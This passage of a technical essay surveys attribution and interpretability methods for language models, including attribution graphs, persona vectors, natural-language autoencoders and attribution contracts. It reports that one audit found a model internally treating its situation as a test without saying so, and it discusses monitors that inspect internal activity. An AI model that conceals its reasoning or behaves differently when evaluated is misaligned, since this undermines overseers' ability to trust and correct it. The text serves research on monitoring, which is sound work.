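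"Revealed" here means that a person recognized a pattern. Before discussing their definitions, two raters agreed on 47 to 71 percent of cases, depending on the benchmark. Afterwards they agreed on 88 percent of the coding cases. The most common pattern was a relevant word with too little weight, such as "commas" in an instruction not to use any. Another was an irrelevant token with too much weight, such as "(a" in a coding prompt. A typo or an unrelated number would probably get this second label, which would be correct but would only mean that the token mattered for no evident reason.

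The selection of cases also favoured influence that is easy to locate. Tan and colleagues kept only 17 to 41 percent of the failures on each benchmark, mainly because they required a single replacement token that would rescue the answer. In a sample of 60, masking an average of 1.7 top-ranked input tokens changed the model's first choice, so strong redundancy was rare in these cases. More than two tokens may still have mattered, because under the "all" rule masking any one of 101 tokens changes the output. The ten highest-ranked content tokens held about 52 percent of the attribution on average, leaving about 48 percent for the rest.

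In one example, a graph showed the layers at which a wrong token overtook the right one. The prompt told Qwen3-0.6B to repeat a request and then answer it. After repeating the request, the model should have opened its answer with double angle brackets, but it wrote "First", the next word of the prompt. The heatmap had strong scores on both sides. In the graph, the brackets took the lead at layer 16, where their relevance rose from 6.72 to 14.0, and "First" overtook them through contributions at layers 18, 20 and 23. However, the graph's nodes are still tokens at particular layers, so the reader has to infer the likely reason for the error, which is that the model simply went on copying.

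Graphs can also use features as nodes. A feature is a direction in the network's internal activity that corresponds to something recognizable. Researchers find features by training a second network to reconstruct that activity from a few components. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) draws such graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model names the capital of the state containing Dallas, for instance, the path runs from "Dallas" through features for Texas to "Austin". Such a graph could show whether 087 activates something related to owls early in the network or only raises the logit of "owl" at the end, as token entanglement would suggest.

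Anthropic's *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model* estimated that understanding a feature graph takes a few hours, even for prompts of only tens of words. Making a graph readable also requires pruning, which can discard distributed influence. Tan and colleagues dropped every node with a relevance below 0.01. If 101 tokens shared a logit difference of 1 equally, each would have a relevance of about 0.0099, and all of them would be dropped. Their rule for edges is safer because it keeps the strongest edges in each layer until they cover 85 percent of that layer's relevance. With 101 equal edges, it would keep at least 86.

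### Many weak inputs along one direction

Internal directions are useful for distributed influence because many small contributions can add up along them. *Persona Vectors*, by Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025), shows how to find such a direction for a character trait. The researchers prompted a model to show a trait, such as sycophancy, and then to avoid it, averaged its internal activity over each set of answers, and took the difference. For new prompts, how far the activity at the last prompt token lay along this direction predicted how strongly the answer would show the trait, before the model began writing. The prediction worked mainly between different kinds of prompt and was weaker among similar ones.

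This can work even when single tokens look negligible. For example, suppose each of 101 tokens adds 0.1 along a direction u in a space of 4,000 dimensions, plus a random vector of length 1. For one token, the random part typically contributes about 0.016 along u. For all 101, the shared part adds up to 10.1, while the random parts largely cancel, leaving about 0.16. The signal is therefore about 6 times the noise for one token and 64 times for the whole prompt. If attention averages the contributions instead of adding them, it divides both signal and noise by 101, so the ratio stays the same.

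Attribution can also target the position along u instead of the output. If the model with 101 French words counts them along u and answers in French once the count passes 50, removing one word leaves the answer unchanged but lowers the count from 101 to 100. Leave-one-out scores for the count would therefore give each word an equal share, as under the sum rule, and take only 102 runs, compared with the million or so that sampled Shapley values needed for majority. This approach fails if the redundancy arises earlier. For example, if attention averages the French words so that one of them moves the hidden state as far as 101 do, removing a word doesn't change the position along u either.

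A direction that predicts behaviour doesn't necessarily cause it, a distinction Velmurugan also drew for numbers and animals. Chen and colleagues also induced the traits by adding their vectors to the model's activity, which is better evidence of control. But they had to name each trait before building its vector, so persona vectors share the main weakness of rewriting.

### Turning activity into text

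Some newer tools don't need a trait chosen in advance. The Jacobian lens, for example, reads out words for the concepts a model represents at its intermediate layers. It uses gradients averaged over many token positions, some of which are very noisy. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, grouped similar activity into clusters and learned to discount those that gave poor results. In their preliminary results, the new version more reliably revealed the intermediate concepts behind a model's reasoning.

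*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) trains two copies of the model under study. One learns to describe a list of the model's internal numbers in words, and the other learns to rebuild the numbers from the description. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction. In three Claude models, the descriptions became more informative as training went on, and they could include a user's gender or occupation when the context only implied it. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, they also revealed cases in which the model internally represented its situation as a test without mentioning this in its output.

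A conclusion such as "the user is a nurse" may rest on a dozen small hints. Unlike a heatmap, a description can state that conclusion even though no token in the prompt does, but it doesn't list the hints. To find them, an investigator would have to rewrite or remove parts of the prompt and see whether the description changes, and redundancy would cause the same difficulties as before.

It is also unclear how far to trust the wording of the descriptions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that their training doesn't explicitly reward faithful descriptions. A false detail could remain if it does little harm to the reconstruction. They therefore checked their case studies with independent methods, such as varying the prompt.

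In December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team was concerned that reading a model's outputs and written reasoning would catch fewer problems as models did more of their thinking without writing it down (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). The team therefore saw a more urgent need to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect internal activity directly. It had moved away from its long-term aim of fully explaining neural networks and towards safety work that could produce benefits within 6 to 18 months. One reason was the need to investigate misbehaviour, which often requires finding out which parts of the context drove a model's decision. An investigator can use a description as a lead and test it by other means, but a monitor that runs unattended has to be right much more often.

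### Is the problem an unstated question?

A different diagnosis is that attribution methods often disagree because they answer different questions. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, argues that scores for generated text have no fixed meaning until someone specifies a "contract" with five parts:

- the quantity to explain, such as a logit or a probability
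- what stays fixed during the attribution
- the output in question, such as one token or a whole answer
- the process that generates the text
- the features that can receive credit.

In Nguyen's example, a model translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". If every earlier token can receive credit for "noir", most of the credit goes to "Le chien est", which the model has just written. If only the prompt can receive credit, most of it goes to "black". Both results are correct, but it is a mistake to conclude from the first that the prompt didn't matter. Nguyen calls this mistake the self-attribution fallacy.

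Nguyen measured the effect with integrated gradients on 120 short factual questions. The model's own earlier words received 29 percent of the attribution and the question received 25 percent. Excluding the model's words also changed the ranking of the prompt tokens, which had a correlation of only 0.63 with the original ranking. Switching from the logit to the log-probability of the same token changed the ranking more, with a correlation of 0.57. Some of this disagreement may be numerical error, because the model sends each token to a few of its many subnetworks and this choice can change abruptly along the integration path. In a separate test on 60 of the questions, the sum of the scores differed from the correct total by a median of 47 percent, even with 200 integration steps.

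Attribution scores for tone depend heavily on what is held fixed. Suppose a formal prompt leads a model to begin its reply with "Dear Sir or Madam". If we hold that opening fixed and attribute the formality of a later word, the prompt may score close to zero, because the opening is enough on its own to keep the reply formal. The prompt and the opening are then redundant, as in the any rule. Scoring the whole reply avoids part of this problem because the score then includes the opening words, which depend on the prompt alone.

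*Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* presents CAGE, a method that instead passes credit back through the generated text. CAGE scores how much each earlier part of the text, including the prompt, influenced each generated sentence. It sets negative scores to zero, rescales the rest to add up to 1, and multiplies the shares along each path. If the opening gets 80 percent of the credit for a later sentence, and the prompt's greeting gets half the credit for the opening, the greeting gets 40 percent of the credit for the later sentence by that route. The rescaling hides how strong the influence was. It also needs at least one positive score, and leave-one-out would produce none under "any" or "majority".

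Stating the question settles some of the disagreements in earlier sections. The 101 tokens can look irrelevant on the probability scale and influential on the log-odds scale without contradiction, because the two scales belong to different contracts. But even if we fix all five parts of the contract for a prompt that follows the majority rule, leave-one-out still gives each token zero and the Shapley value is still 1/101. The contract doesn't specify which other tokens are present when we measure a token's effect. If we added that as a sixth part, both scores would be correct answers to different questions.

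Other failures would remain. When a surrogate fitted with too few masks highlights ten arbitrary tokens out of 101, its estimate is wrong, and defining more clearly what it should estimate won't correct the error. Nguyen allows for such errors, and treats the complaint by Pramanik and colleagues that simpler methods miss higher-order effects as a criticism within a contract.

A contract also doesn't explain why an effect occurs, because the scores computed from the value function don't contain the reason. A contract could specify that credit goes to tone or to an internal feature related to owls. Asking about the influence of either would be better for 087, but answering would still require experiments on the tone or the feature.
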